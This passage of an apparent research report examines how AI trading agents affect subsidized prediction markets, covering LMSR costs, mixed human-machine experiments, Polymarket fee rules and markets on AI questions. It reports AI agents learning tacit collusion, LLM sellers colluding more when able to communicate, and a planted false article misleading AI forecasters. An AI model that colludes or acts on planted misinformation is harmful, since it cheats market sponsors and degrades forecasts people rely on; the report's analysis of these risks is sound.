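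In a mixed market, somebody could profit by correcting the mistake. Suppose the article leads the AIs to push an LMSR price from 80% down to 40%, but the freight broker knows the chance is 90%. With b at 100, she expects to make 55.1 by correcting the price, instead of the 3.7 she would have made from 80%. Nearly all of her gain comes from the AIs, which lose 51.4 on average. If only AIs trade and the article misleads all of them, the price stays at 40%.

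Using models from several companies might not prevent this. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that followed the gap between price and value. The remaining behavior was more similar between more capable models, but having the same developer made no clear difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The result also concerns trading habits rather than factual errors, which may be why mixing models looked more useful in Begin and colleagues' experiment.

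### Learning not to compete

AI agents might also learn to trade less aggressively to protect their profits, as the programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated did. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, if the four informed traders together trade only as much as a single informed trader would, each makes $12.50 instead of $10, and the price reflects only 50% of what they know instead of 80%.

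Dou and colleagues found that programs reach this result in two ways. They can learn to punish aggressive trading, but only if informed orders don't move the price too much and noise is low enough for the price to reveal such trading. In noisier markets, programs learn to trade cautiously by accident. A program may drop an aggressive strategy after unlucky results and never learn that luck was the cause. If the results are lucky, it keeps using the strategy and eventually learns its true value. Over time, aggressive strategies disappear, even if they would earn an individual program the most.

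Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word normally means a secret agreement. The objection matters for the law, but the price is less informative whatever the behavior is called.

Neither route carries over easily to LLM forecasters. The simulated programs all had the same settings and learned entirely through repeated trading. Newer learning methods also need many repetitions. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two sellers that could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of the simulations they learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. An LLM forecaster's underlying model usually doesn't change in response to its trading results. Training it on trading profits over thousands of simulated markets would bring it much closer to the conditions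 in these studies.

A language model might also cooperate without that training, since the text it learned from includes material about cartels. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which AI sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Some models colluded more readily than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behavior. Those agents were selling goods rather than forecasting. Galanis's agents seemed poor at the planning that a system of punishments requires. Their markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and they revealed more of their information in those rounds even when trading would continue. Agents taking their final turn in other rounds weren't noticeably more honest, though they had nothing left to lose by being honest.

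Trading gently is also a bad strategy for a group of AIs in an LMSR, because their combined profit is highest, on average, when the closing price is right. If the right price is 90% and the AIs stop at 80% after a 50% opening, they give up 3.7 of the 36.8 in profit they could have expected. Having one agent do the research for all of them would be a better strategy, since it would save money without making the price less accurate.

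Sponsors face a greater risk of overpaying when AI-run firms set the price of keeping an order book active. Programs that bid against each other in hundreds of Kalshi's market-maker auctions would be in a similar position to Frick's sellers, and could learn to keep their bids high. This is an inference from simulations and isn't evidence about how Kalshi's bidders behave.

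## Experiments with humans and machines in one market

When every trader is a program, mistakes that the programs share may go unnoticed. Adding people could fix this, and a few researchers have tested the idea by running the same questions in human-only, machine-only and mixed markets. In the main experiments, the researchers funded an automated market maker, as a sponsor would. The trading programs were much simpler than today's language models.

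### Predicting football plays

The earliest work came from the Center for Collective Intelligence at MIT. In *Simulating prediction markets that include human and automated agents*, Chang (2009) mixed neural networks, tuned to trade well, with simpler programs that stood in for live human traders. Two kinds of stand-in followed fixed rules, and a third used combined data from people in lab experiments. Some mixes outperformed either neural networks or stand-ins alone. But the simulation couldn't reproduce people's ability to notice things the programmer left out, which is a large part of what they might add.

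Nagar and Malone, in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions*, then ran the experiment with 351 people. Groups of 15 to 19 watched a recorded American football game. The researchers stopped the video just before a play and opened a three-and-a-half-minute market on whether the team would run with the ball or pass it. Ten neural networks also traded in half of each session's 20 markets. The networks had data on which of its four attempts to advance the ball the team was on, how many yards it still needed, and whether the previous play was a pass. They also traded on the same 20 plays without people.

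| Market | Brier score (lower is better) | Favored the right play, out of 200 markets | Approximate cost to a sponsor with b at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.197 | 139 | $11.80 |
| Machine-only | 0.172 | 142 | $17.50 |
| Mixed | 0.150 | 166 | $22.10 |

The accuracy figures come from Nagar's 2013 thesis of the same title. The last column applies the LMSR formula to the thesis's average log scores, assuming that every market opened at 50%. The mixed market would have cost a sponsor the most because it was the most accurate. If the sponsor had opened each mixed market at the machine-only price and the closing price had stayed the same, the sponsor would have paid only about $4.60, all for the accuracy that people added.

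The human traders added what they saw in the video. Before two of the plays, the team lined up in a "shotgun" formation, a sign to fans that a pass is likely. The human-only markets gave a pass a 70% chance on one play and 77% on the other, while the machine-only markets gave it 31% and 14.5%. Both plays were passes, and the mixed markets favored a pass both times. A plain average of the human-only and machine-only prices would have favored the wrong answer on the second play, giving a pass about a 46% chance.

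The differences in log score were statistically significant, but all 600 markets covered the same 20 plays from one game. The mixed markets also had ten more traders than the human-only ones. Nagar concedes that the ten networks were too similar, since they all used the same code and training data. A current model that accepts video could probably recognize a shotgun formation, so people would lose some of their advantage if somebody repeated the experiment.

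Nagar and Malone suggest that people could also put their routine knowledge into a program and trade by hand when they think they can do better. The freight broker from the earlier examples could let an agent read the public documents and trade by hand only when her clients told her something.

A larger test took place on DAGGRE, a forecasting project funded by a US intelligence research agency. Its market linked related questions, so a trade on one could change the price of another. Over a year and a half, three trading programs and a few thousand people traded there. The project's researchers reported in 2013 that all three programs outperformed most of the human traders and that overall market activity increased. Outperforming most traders may not be difficult, however, because most traders on Almanis made prices slightly less accurate.

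### Predicting which studies will replicate

A team based at Pennsylvania State University has run the experiments most like the markets that sponsors fund. The questions were whether published social science findings would replicate, meaning that another team would get the same result with new data. Sponsors can use such forecasts because replications are slow and expensive.

The team's programs, which were not language models, each represented one past study whose replication result was known. Each program bought only one type of contract, either "will replicate" or "won't replicate". It traded when a new paper resembled its study closely enough and the price was low enough. Resemblance depended on 41 features, such as the reported p-values, the number of authors and whether the paper acknowledged funding. During training, programs that lost money dropped out, and altered copies of profitable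 ones replaced them.

Such programs don't trade on papers that are unlike anything in their training data. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier version traded on only about a third of findings and was right on 89.4% of those.

Human traders can prompt the programs to trade. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2023), in *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work*, ran 12 LMSR markets with 33 graduate students. The programs made no trades in five of the markets when run alone, but they traded in four of those five when students took part, probably because a student's trade could make a contract cheap enough for a program to buy. The average distance between the final price and the outcome was 0.497 in the mixed markets and 0.552 in the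 machine-only ones. This difference could be due to chance, and leaving every price at 50 cents would have given an average of 0.500.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran the main experiment in April 2023 and reported it in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). They used 30 findings, five from each of six fields. They trained the programs on 402 earlier replications and recruited researchers from each field, who received the papers two days in advance. The LMSR markets stayed open for 12 hours. Each program had $500 and each person had $25 per market, and both could trade only one contract at a time. People received $40 for taking part, plus their final cash from one of the five markets, chosen at random.

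| Field | Error, machine-only | Error, mixed | Error, human-only | People who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 | 14 of 33 (42%) |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Marketing | 0.430 | 0.490 | none run | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| Political science | 0.480 | 0.386 | none run | 18 of 37 (49%) |
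| Education | 0.458 | 0.488 | none run | 13 of 31 (42%) |

The results of Chakravorti and colleagues don't support their conclusion that mixed markets "consistently matched or outperformed" human-only and machine-only ones. Human-only markets were clearly ahead in psychology, and machine-only markets did better than mixed ones in marketing and education. On the 15 questions that all three kinds covered, the average error was 0.443 for human-only markets, 0.453 for mixed and 0.484 for machine-only.

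In sociology, the mixed markets' large lead over the human-only markets also depends on one price that looks like an error. For one finding, the study lists a human-only price of 23 cents but records the prediction as "will replicate", which requires a price above 50. If 23 is a misprint for 77, the human-only error falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the mixed markets' 0.424.

Average error is a poor measure here because it rewards overconfidence. Of the 30 findings, 17 replicated, so a forecaster who called every finding certain to replicate would have had an average error of 0.433, lower than the 0.454 for mixed markets and 0.470 for machine-only markets across all 30. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Calculated from the published prices, it is 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the machine-only markets, compared with 0.250 for pricing every finding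 at 50 cents.

The programs barely distinguished between findings. Their markets for all 30 closed between 61 and 76 cents, favoring replication. Adding people to such a market is a weak test of whether people and capable machines complement each other, because these machines had so little to contribute.

The 15 shared questions also make it possible to check whether trading combined the two groups' views well.

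| Forecast | Brier score on the 15 shared questions |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the human-only and machine-only prices | 0.239 |
| Human-only market | 0.244 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Mixed market | 0.258 |
| Machine-only market | 0.262 |

With only 15 questions, this list could easily have come out in a different order by chance. If the sociology price is a misprint, the human-only score improves to 0.208 and the plain average to 0.223. Still, these scores give no evidence that a sponsor gained by having the two groups trade together instead of running them separately and averaging the results.

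One psychology finding that failed to replicate illustrates what may have gone wrong. The human-only market put its chance of replicating at 17%, the machine-only market at 71%, and the mixed market closed at 57%. A person with $25 could buy only about 40 contracts at 60 cents, whereas the researchers gave each program enough money to last the whole 12 hours. They also slowed the programs' trading and adjusted the LMSR to keep the two sides in balance. The final price therefore depended partly on how much influence the researchers gave each side, and other settings could have produced a different winner.

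Across the six events, 88 of 214 participants, or 41%, made a profit. The other 59% didn't all lose money, because some never traded. Chakravorti and colleagues count only 97 active participants, which is hard to reconcile with the event totals. The profit figures don't separate people in mixed markets from people in human-only ones, so they can't show whether the programs took money from the people, even in psychology, where the smallest share of people made a profit.

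### Bots on Manifold and Omen

Experiments that last a day can't show how a market changes over months of machine trading. Researchers could study this on two existing sites, because both use automated market makers and let anyone run a bot.

Manifold would be easier to study because it labels bots and makes trading records public. A researcher could compare what bots and people earn and check whether people who lose to bots keep trading, but no independent study seems to have done this. A person who copies a language model's forecast by hand would still be counted as human. Play money also limits the comparison, since someone who loses 1,000 mana to a bot loses little except standing on the site. Some people also manipulate prices, so a bot's profit may come from correcting those prices.

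Omen is a real-money forecasting site sponsored by GnosisDAO, the organization through which holders of Gnosis' cryptocurrency decide how to spend its money. GnosisDAO gives the agents that create Omen's markets a budget to fund them, according to *Omen 2.0*, a funding request from the developers of the site's new interface. A co-founder of Olas explains in *The Prediction Agent Economy* that these agents have so far had no real profit motive. They create markets from current events more or less automatically, so GnosisDAO is funding questions that nobody in particular needs answered.

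Besides any trading profits, an agent's owner earns rewards for locking up enough of Olas' cryptocurrency, a practice called staking, if the agent is active enough each day. The co-founder describes this as a way to keep agents running before they become reliably profitable. An agent can therefore lose money on its forecasts and still earn money for its owner, so activity on Omen is weak evidence that forecasting there is profitable.

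Olas' own figures mostly measure activity. *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (Olas, 2026) reports 362 active agents on June 14, 2026, and 521,000 transactions over the previous 30 days. That is about 48 transactions per agent per day, but the total includes collecting winnings and paying other agents for research as well as placing bets. The number of agents has hardly changed since July 2025, when Gnosis reported 361.

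Olas also claims that its agents' predictions were right 68% of the time over those 30 days. Olas (2024) had claimed 79% in November 2024, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither figure shows that the agents made a profit, because profit also depends on the prices they paid. The company behind the agents claims that over 37% of those it runs on Polymarket are in profit, compared with less than half that share of human traders, according to a story on MEXC. The human share would then be below 19%, but about 40% of all Polymarket accounts are in profit in Akey and colleagues' data. The two figures may cover different periods. Polymarket, unlike Omen, uses an order book, so the claim wouldn't show that the agents profit on Omen.

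Outsiders could check who profits on Omen, because a public dashboard identifies trades by known AI agents and the blockchain records every account's results, but no independent study of those profits seems to exist. Such a study would still have to establish which accounts trade without human control. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed ten projects that offer AI investment agents for cryptocurrency and found that most didn't trade on their own. Even for four projects with public account addresses, the researchers couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each trade.

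Omen's prices also probably reflect fewer independent opinions than it has traders. The trading agents buy forecasts from specialized research agents instead of researching questions themselves, and they learn over time which research agents do best. If they learn well, many of them will end up buying from the same few sellers. The co-founder writes that 90% of traders choosing "yes" would be a strong signal, but those traders could be 300 agents that had all bought the same forecast.

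Omen can't show whether machines drive people away, because few people used it to begin with. According to Olas, Gnosis brought in agents because participation was falling and few people returned to markets outside popular subjects like politics and sports. Olas now advertises "eliminating human participation" as part of what makes its markets efficient. But Venky, Leonardo and Diogo (2024), in *GIP-113*, asked GnosisDAO for about $400,000 plus 600 of its GNO tokens, mostly to build and maintain an interface that would bring in more people. One commenter objected that the plan put too little into marketing and that a promised 500% growth in transactions would mean little if the site had only ten a day.

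### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have tracked whether people stop trading after repeated losses to LLM forecasters. The lab experiments, which weren't designed to test this, used older programs, lasted hours rather than months, and gave people money to trade with. Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed eight people who had traded in their 2022 pilot markets, and all eight said the programs hadn't affected their trading, because they knew nothing about how the programs worked. People who had lost their own money to the same labeled bot for six weeks might answer differently.

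Researchers also haven't measured how much of an LMSR sponsor's money goes to people and how much to LLM forecasters, or how much people improve a price that already includes a good model's forecast. On the football plays, the human contribution would have cost a sponsor about $4.60 out of $22.10. With current models and policy questions, that contribution could be close to zero or large enough to justify the whole market.

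A sponsor could test how AI affects whether people keep trading by randomly assigning them for several months to LMSR markets that exclude AI agents, markets that admit them, or markets that open at a model's forecast. If half of the people normally return the following month, detecting a drop to 40% would take nearly 400 people in each group. The total of nearly 1,200 is more than ten times the 97 active participants in the replication markets. The ban on AI would also be hard to enforce because people could ask a chatbot for a forecast before they trade.

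Counting how many people leave wouldn't be enough, because who leaves matters much more. If only about three traders in a market are informed, as the Almanis data suggest, losing the freight broker and one other informed trader could make the forecasts noticeably worse, while losing thirty casual traders could leave them just as accurate.

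## Market rules that change what AI traders earn

A market's operator can change what AI traders earn by changing its fees, timing, payout rules or who may trade. Most of the recent experience with such rules comes from Polymarket, where Finance Magnates judged 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts to be bots in March 2026. Sponsors can only infer from it what the same rules would do in a subsidized market.

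### Fees on people who accept offers

Polymarket charged no trading fees until January 2026, when it introduced one on its 15-minute markets in cryptocurrency prices. The bots that exploited delays in Polymarket's odds there traded when the odds were near 50/50, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, and the fee is highest at that point. Only takers pay it. By the end of March, Polymarket had extended fees to most other subjects. Polymarket's *Fees* gives the formula:

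fee per contract = rate × p × (1 − p)

In September, Polymarket's taker fee rate was 0.07 for crypto, 0.04 for politics and zero for geopolitics. A taker therefore paid 1.75 cents on a 50-cent crypto contract and one cent on a 50-cent political contract. Polymarket changed the rates again on November 20 but kept geopolitics free.

Such a fee can stop a program that profits from half-cent mispricings, but it does little to protect stale quotes. The program in the earlier example that made $106 from an overnight offer would pay only about $2 in fees at the politics rate.

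In an LMSR, the same formula gives a fee of b × rate × (r − p) for moving the price from p to r. With b at 100 and a rate of 0.04, the AI in the export-rules example pays 1.2 to move the price from 50% to 80%, out of an expected profit of 33.1. The freight broker pays 0.4 to move it to 90%, out of an expected profit of 3.7. The fee takes about 4% of the AI's reward and 11% of the broker's, but the sponsor would want it to take a larger share from the AI.

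Qin and Yang used the staggered introduction of fees on Polymarket to estimate the fees' effect. Outside the short crypto markets, their measure of the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.8 cents. Trading also became more one-sided, which often means a larger share of it is informed. They suggest that casual traders left because of the fee, and that makers widened the gap to protect themselves against the better-informed traders who remained. Wash trading fell slightly.

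The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Qin and Yang say that their statistical errors look too small. The median gap across all the markets they compared rose only from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 in early 2026, although the mix of markets changed too. Qin and Yang also date the crypto fee to January, but most longer crypto markets had no fee until March, according to Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026). They may therefore have counted some months without a fee as months with one.

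Fees didn't drive out the fast bots. Armani (2026) found in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* that automated accounts still accounted for 55% of the volume in five-minute crypto markets and 62% in 15-minute ones between mid-February and mid-March. Total trading in short crypto markets kept growing, but Polymarket launched the five-minute markets in February, so we can't tell what volume would have been without the fee. The fees raised $23.7 million in 83 days, and about a fifth to a quarter of that went back to makers.

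Polymarket also refunds part of the fee to its busiest takers. Under the November rules, the top tier gets back 60%, so a program in that tier pays 0.4 cents where a casual trader pays a full cent.

### Delays and batch auctions

An exchange can also hold each taker's order for a fraction of a second, which gives makers time to withdraw a stale quote. Polymarket once used a 500-millisecond delay. A story on MEXC reports that traders noticed Polymarket had removed it without an announcement, apparently in February 2026. By June, Polymarket had a 250-millisecond delay on short-term crypto and finance markets. It cut the crypto delay to 50 milliseconds on August 17 and raised it to 150 on September 4.

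At first, a program could exploit the delay by sending an order, watching the market for a quarter of a second and canceling if the price moved the wrong way. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that from June 5, Polymarket rejected cancellations during the delay and reserved the money behind the order. Qin and Yang's data end in April, so they can't show how the later delays affected the gap between buying and selling prices.

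A delay mainly protects makers that run programs, since a person can't read a headline and cancel an offer in 150 milliseconds. Other exchanges use delays too. Kraken's *Maker Protection* describes one on some of its derivatives markets. Crypto.com makes customers wait three seconds when they bet on sports but exempts its market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). Customers may get a narrower gap between buying and selling prices on a quiet day because makers face less risk, but some offers will vanish as customers try to accept them. A delay does nothing useful in an LMSR, because the formula doesn't respond to news and never withdraws its price.

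Polymarket made another change in August that reduces the effect of last-second price moves. Its short crypto markets used to settle on a single price and now settle on an average. In five-minute markets the average covers 60 seconds, so a jump in Bitcoin's price one second before the end counts for about a sixtieth of what it did before.

Batch auctions, which Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed for shares, go further by collecting orders over a short interval, such as one second, and executing them together at the single price that balances supply and demand. Suppose a maker has left 200 contracts on offer at 42 cents, news makes them worth 95, and two programs each try to buy all 200 in the same batch. Neither gains by arriving first, so they have to outbid each other, and the price rises to about 95 cents. The maker gets nearly full value even if she hasn't seen the news, but if only one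 program reacts to it, that program can still buy at 42 cents.

A sponsor could run an LMSR in the same way, charging everyone in a batch the final price. When several AIs compete to move the price from 50% to 80%, they buy 138.6 contracts at 80 cents each and pay 110.9 instead of 91.6. The sponsor saves 19.3, which is all the profit the AIs expected. A lone AI, however, would stop at about 66% in the first batch, because buying more raises the price of every contract it buys, and finish the correction in later batches.

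On a policy question that stays open for six months, the sponsor could process trades in one batch a day. A person with a job could then respond to the morning's news on the same terms as a program, and the sponsor would give up only price changes within the day. None of this has been tested directly in forecasting markets, and the estimates of savings from ending races to trade first come from stock markets.

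### Closing before the answer comes out

The simplest rule for scheduled news is to stop trading before the release. Under Kalshi's *CORECPI* terms, trading in a contract on US core inflation ends at 8:25 a.m., five minutes before the government publishes the figure. Other Kalshi contracts on economic statistics stop trading one minute before the release.

In the LMSR example, closing early saves the sponsor nearly half its spending without making the forecast less useful. Diercks, Katz and Wright found that Kalshi's markets on economic data, including inflation, give well-calibrated forecasts. This suggests that early closing is compatible with good prices, although their study didn't test the rule.

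Export rules are harder to handle because a ministry can announce them at any time. A customs agency that needs a month's notice could close the market a month before the earliest likely date and pay nothing for later news, but it would then get no updates if the plans changed. Alternatively, the sponsor could cancel every trade made after the news broke, but someone would have to decide when that was, and a few traders would have a lot of money at stake in the decision.

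### Market makers that control their own losses

A sponsor who uses an LMSR has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade. In 2010, Abraham Othman, David Pennock, Daniel Reeves and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a version in which b grows with the number of contracts sold:

b = α × (q₁ + q₂)

Here α is a small number that the sponsor chooses. The prices of "yes" and "no" now add up to a little more than a dollar. With α at 0.036, each costs 52.5 cents when the market is evenly balanced. With enough trading on both sides, the excess over a dollar can cover the sponsor's whole loss.

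This protects a sponsor from spending heavily on a question nobody cares about, but it doesn't favor private knowledge. If the export-rules market opens with b at 20, the AI expects to earn about 6 instead of 33 for the first correction, but the broker's reward also falls, from 3.7 to about 0.7. The broker's reward would rise again only if many people traded, and an obscure question doesn't attract many traders.

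The pm-AMM, which Moallemi and Robinson published in 2024, deals with when the money goes. Its formula suits questions whose probability changes gradually, such as which team will win a basketball game, where the lead drifts up and down until time runs out. Under that assumption, the fund's expected loss per day is

value of the fund / (2 × days left)

whatever the current price. Because the loss rate rises as the end approaches, Moallemi and Robinson also give a version that shrinks the amount on offer with the square root of the time left. The expected loss is then the same every day. A $100 fund on a 100-day question loses an average of 50 cents a day, or $50 in total, and its owner gradually withdraws the other $50.

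If the same fund kept its offers at full size, it would still hold about $32 on average with ten days left, and would lose all of it by the end. With shrinking offers, it loses only $5 in those ten days. This saves the sponsor money when the answer is about to come out anyway, but it also makes the price easier to move. The formula spreads losses evenly only if news arrives gradually. If a single announcement settles the question, the fund can still lose everything it has left.

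### Rewards for posting offers

On an order book, rewards can keep market makers quoting where they would otherwise lose too much to informed traders. For the US college basketball tournament in March 2026, Polymarket paid rewards at a rate of $60,000 a day on each game's main market while the game was being played. An offer had to stay up for at least 3.5 seconds to qualify.

People have gamed these programs. In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 2.0 million trades that Polymarket had matched but that failed before becoming final. They attributed nearly half of the failures to deliberate cancellation. Some traders cancelled to escape losing bets, and others to collect rewards for posting offers. They would have lost $103.7 million if the cancelled trades had gone through, counting every kind of abuse and not only the reward schemes. The attackers used large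 numbers of disposable accounts, so banning one did little to stop them. Polymarket has fixed part of the problem.

What an exchange pays for determines how traders will try to cheat. Paying for standing offers attracts offers that traders hope nobody accepts, while paying for completed trades may lead people to trade with themselves. Polymarket pays makers rebates on completed trades, but the rebates come out of the taker's fee and are at most 15% of it under the November rules. Someone in the top tier on both sides of a trade would get back 75% of the fee, so trading with oneself still loses money unless it earns some other reward.

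The new rebates also favor big makers. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* sets a minimum of $200,000 in weighted volume over 30 days, so a person who occasionally posts a few offers gets no rebate. The separate rewards for standing offers are unchanged.

Kalshi has introduced finer price steps. According to its *API Changelog* (2026), some markets were due to move in late July to steps as small as a fifth of a cent in the middle of the price range and a tenth of a cent near the ends. Finer steps allow narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, but they also let a program get ahead of a person's offer by improving on it by a fifth of a cent. If the US experiment with larger steps for shares is a guide, finer steps could also lead to more algorithmic trading and less research.

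Average gaps are a poor way to judge any of these programs. Dalen proposes measuring how much each group of traders actually benefits from a narrower quoted gap when it trades. An exchange could calculate this separately for slow and fast accounts from its own records.

### Limits on who trades and how much

A sponsor can cap what each person may stake. With b at 100 and a $30 limit, one AI could move the export-rules price from 50% to only 63%, rather than 80%. But three accounts running the same AI could together move it to 79.7%. The limit would also restrict the broker, who could move the price from 80% to only about 85%. Kalshi's core inflation contract has a threshold of seven million contracts per member, which is far too high to affect anyone in a small sponsored market.

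A cap therefore needs identity checks, which make it harder for one person to open several accounts. These checks can't show who or what chose a trade, which is the main problem with a pool for humans only. Suppose the sponsor bans AI accounts. A man who knows nothing about export rules asks a chatbot for a forecast, gets 80%, and buys by hand until the price reaches that level. He passes the identity check and collects the 33.1 that the AI would have earned.

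Watching how people trade doesn't solve this, because a filter based on trading patterns would exclude some humans and still miss the man with the chatbot, who trades only once. Armani counts 231 outside tools registered with Polymarket, including chat programs that let a person bet with one tap, and their users' trades look just like a bot's. Organizers can supervise people in a room for an afternoon, but they can't supervise people at home for six months.

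If the ban did keep AI traders out, the price might become less accurate. Careless bets placed overnight could go uncorrected until morning, and people would miss documents that a model can read in seconds. In experiments with mixed markets, adding programs to human traders improved forecasts of football plays but not of replications, where the programs had very little information.

Separate pools for people and machines would show the sponsor what each group adds, but the sponsor would pay twice for whatever both groups know. It would also have to hide the machine market's price until the human market closed, or people could copy it. A pool for machines is hard to justify when the sponsor can run several models itself and average their answers.

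### Paying only for improvement on a machine forecast

A sponsor can publish a model's forecast and pay only for improvements on it, instead of trying to keep models out. The sponsor can do this by setting the opening price of a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market to that forecast. A trader who only repeats the forecast then earns nothing.

The sponsor could also skip the market and score each forecaster separately against the machine. Forecasters must then lose money when their forecasts score worse than the machine's. Suppose the machine gives 80%, and someone who knows nothing more reports 90%. With b at 100, she gains 11.8 if the event happens and loses 69.3 if it doesn't, for an average loss of 4.4. If the sponsor waives losses because volunteers dislike them, she gains 9.4 on average by exaggerating.

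Choosing the forecast is awkward because models and the news keep changing. If a better model comes out next week and gives 90%, anyone who runs it can take the broker's 3.7. The sponsor can respond by running the new model itself and trading on the result. This costs it nothing overall, because its agent's winnings come from its own market maker. It should pause the market while the model runs so that nobody can trade ahead of the expected update.

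Traders also have reasons to make the published forecast worse. A trader could plant a false article like the one in the earlier example, which raised the broker's reward for correcting the price from 3.7 to 55.1. In that example, most of the reward came from the AIs that the article had misled. If the article instead misleads the sponsor's model and the market opens at 40%, the sponsor pays the whole reward, which is $551 when b is 1,000. The sponsor can reduce this risk by using only documents published before it announced the question, though this leaves out recent news, or by combining several models that rely on different sources.

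A subtler problem is that people gain by keeping information from the model. The broker might normally mention the draft licences in her trade newsletter, but if she knows that a sponsor will open a market next month, she gains by staying quiet until the model has made its forecast.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it reduces | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on takers | Profits from small, frequent mispricings | Wider gaps and fewer casual traders | Polymarket in 2026, size uncertain |
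| Delay on takers | Makers' losses to slightly faster programs | Offers that vanish before people can accept them | In use on Polymarket, but no estimate of its effect on gaps |
| Batch auctions | Rewards for arriving first | Less frequent prices, and little benefit without competing traders | Theory and estimates from shares |
| Early closing | Payment for reading an announcement first | No later updates, and unscheduled news is hard to handle | Routine on Kalshi, saving calculated for an LMSR |
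| b that grows with trading | Spending on questions few people trade | Small rewards for private knowledge on those questions | Theory |
| pm-AMM with shrinking offers | Payments in the final days | A price that is easier to push near the end | Theory that assumes gradual news |
| Rewards for posting offers | Makers' net losses to informed traders | Gaming, and money that goes mostly to large programs | Abuse on Polymarket |
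| Limits per person | How much one agent can win | Informed people can't finish a correction | Calculation, and known use of multiple accounts |
| Human-only pool | Winnings of openly automated accounts | Mistakes that programs would have corrected | Small experiments with older programs, mixed results |
| Payment over a machine forecast | Payment for cheap public analysis | A larger reserve, and a reason to mislead the model | Calculation for an LMSR |

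## Whether prices on AI questions remain useful for governance

A governance body, such as an AI regulator or a ministry planning for new technology, might consult a forecasting market about when AI systems will gain a dangerous ability. Markets on AI questions have some problems that the export-rules market doesn't. The best-informed people often work for the companies involved, and many of the questions won't be settled for years.

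### The markets on AI questions

The busiest regular market on AI is on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month. It settles on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where users compare models' responses. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), a promotional page built on exchange data, reports that monthly volume in Polymarket's version ranged from $2.9 million to $36.3 million between August 2025 and October 2026. Volume fell from $29.0 million in January 2026 to $4.2 million in October, although the exchanges as a whole grew quickly. Kalshi's version, which covers named models instead of companies, had only $97,000 in volume in October.

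Each total covers many contracts, some of which attract few traders. Struct, a site that tracks trading data, recorded 221 traders and $129,000 of volume for the contract on whether OpenAI would have the third-best model at the end of January 2026.

The prices of these "best AI model" contracts forecast only a ranking based on users' preferences in text chat, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn little from them. On November 24, Polymarket's price implied a 97.25% chance that Google would finish the month at the top of that ranking. Kalshi and Polymarket also check the December ranking two hours apart and break ties differently, with Polymarket using alphabetical order if scores are still tied.

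Exchanges also list contracts on when companies will release new models. A contract on an AI law would count as political in the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), where the median political market drew $26,521, compared with $5,817 across all subjects. These figures don't separate out AI laws or incidents, so they are only a rough guide to those markets.

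Questions with longer horizons appear on Metaculus and Manifold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND, reports that prediction markets put the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gave 2047 for a related but stricter definition. Few forecasts of this kind have resolved, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are.

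It is unclear whether any AI regulator or laboratory has based a decision on the market price of an AI question. The US Defense Department planned a market on events in the Middle East but cancelled it in 2003. One objection was that terrorists might trade to distract attention from their real targets (Rasooly and Rozzi 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). Central bankers have at least studied prediction-market prices. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach 2026) cites a Federal Reserve working paper in which Kalshi's market on the day before every meeting since 2022 matched the interest-rate decision made at that meeting. This is evidence that the market was accurate on a heavily traded, short-term question, but it doesn't show that officials acted on the price.

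### Reading a price, watching it and comparing policies

The simplest way to use a price is to read it as a probability and compare it with the probability above which action is worthwhile. Suppose preparing for a new AI capability would cost a ministry $2 million, and being unprepared when it arrived would cost $10 million. The ministry should prepare if the chance of the capability arriving is above 20%. At a price of 60%, an error of 15 points would not change the decision, but at 22% an error of three points could.

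A governance body can also watch for sudden changes. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, compares two jumps in Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. The price rose 11 points after the June debate, but four hours later it was only two points above where it had started. It rose by the same amount after the assassination attempt in July and stayed there. Nechepurenko proposes an index that gives more weight to a move if it persists, if most of the trading is in one direction, and if many traders take part.

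The index would be risky to use on a small AI market. Nechepurenko notes that one-sided trading can also be a sign of manipulation. One person with many accounts can look like a crowd. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, some AI bots look for suspected insider trades and tell people to follow them. A single bet can therefore start a rush that resembles broad agreement. A sudden move still justifies calling an expert, because a false alarm wastes an hour, but it isn't a good reason to issue an emergency order.

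Market prices are harder to use for comparing policies. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome, and they recommend conditional questions. An exchange could run one market on the chance of a serious AI incident if a testing law passes and another on the chance if it doesn't, then cancel the trades in the market whose condition isn't met.

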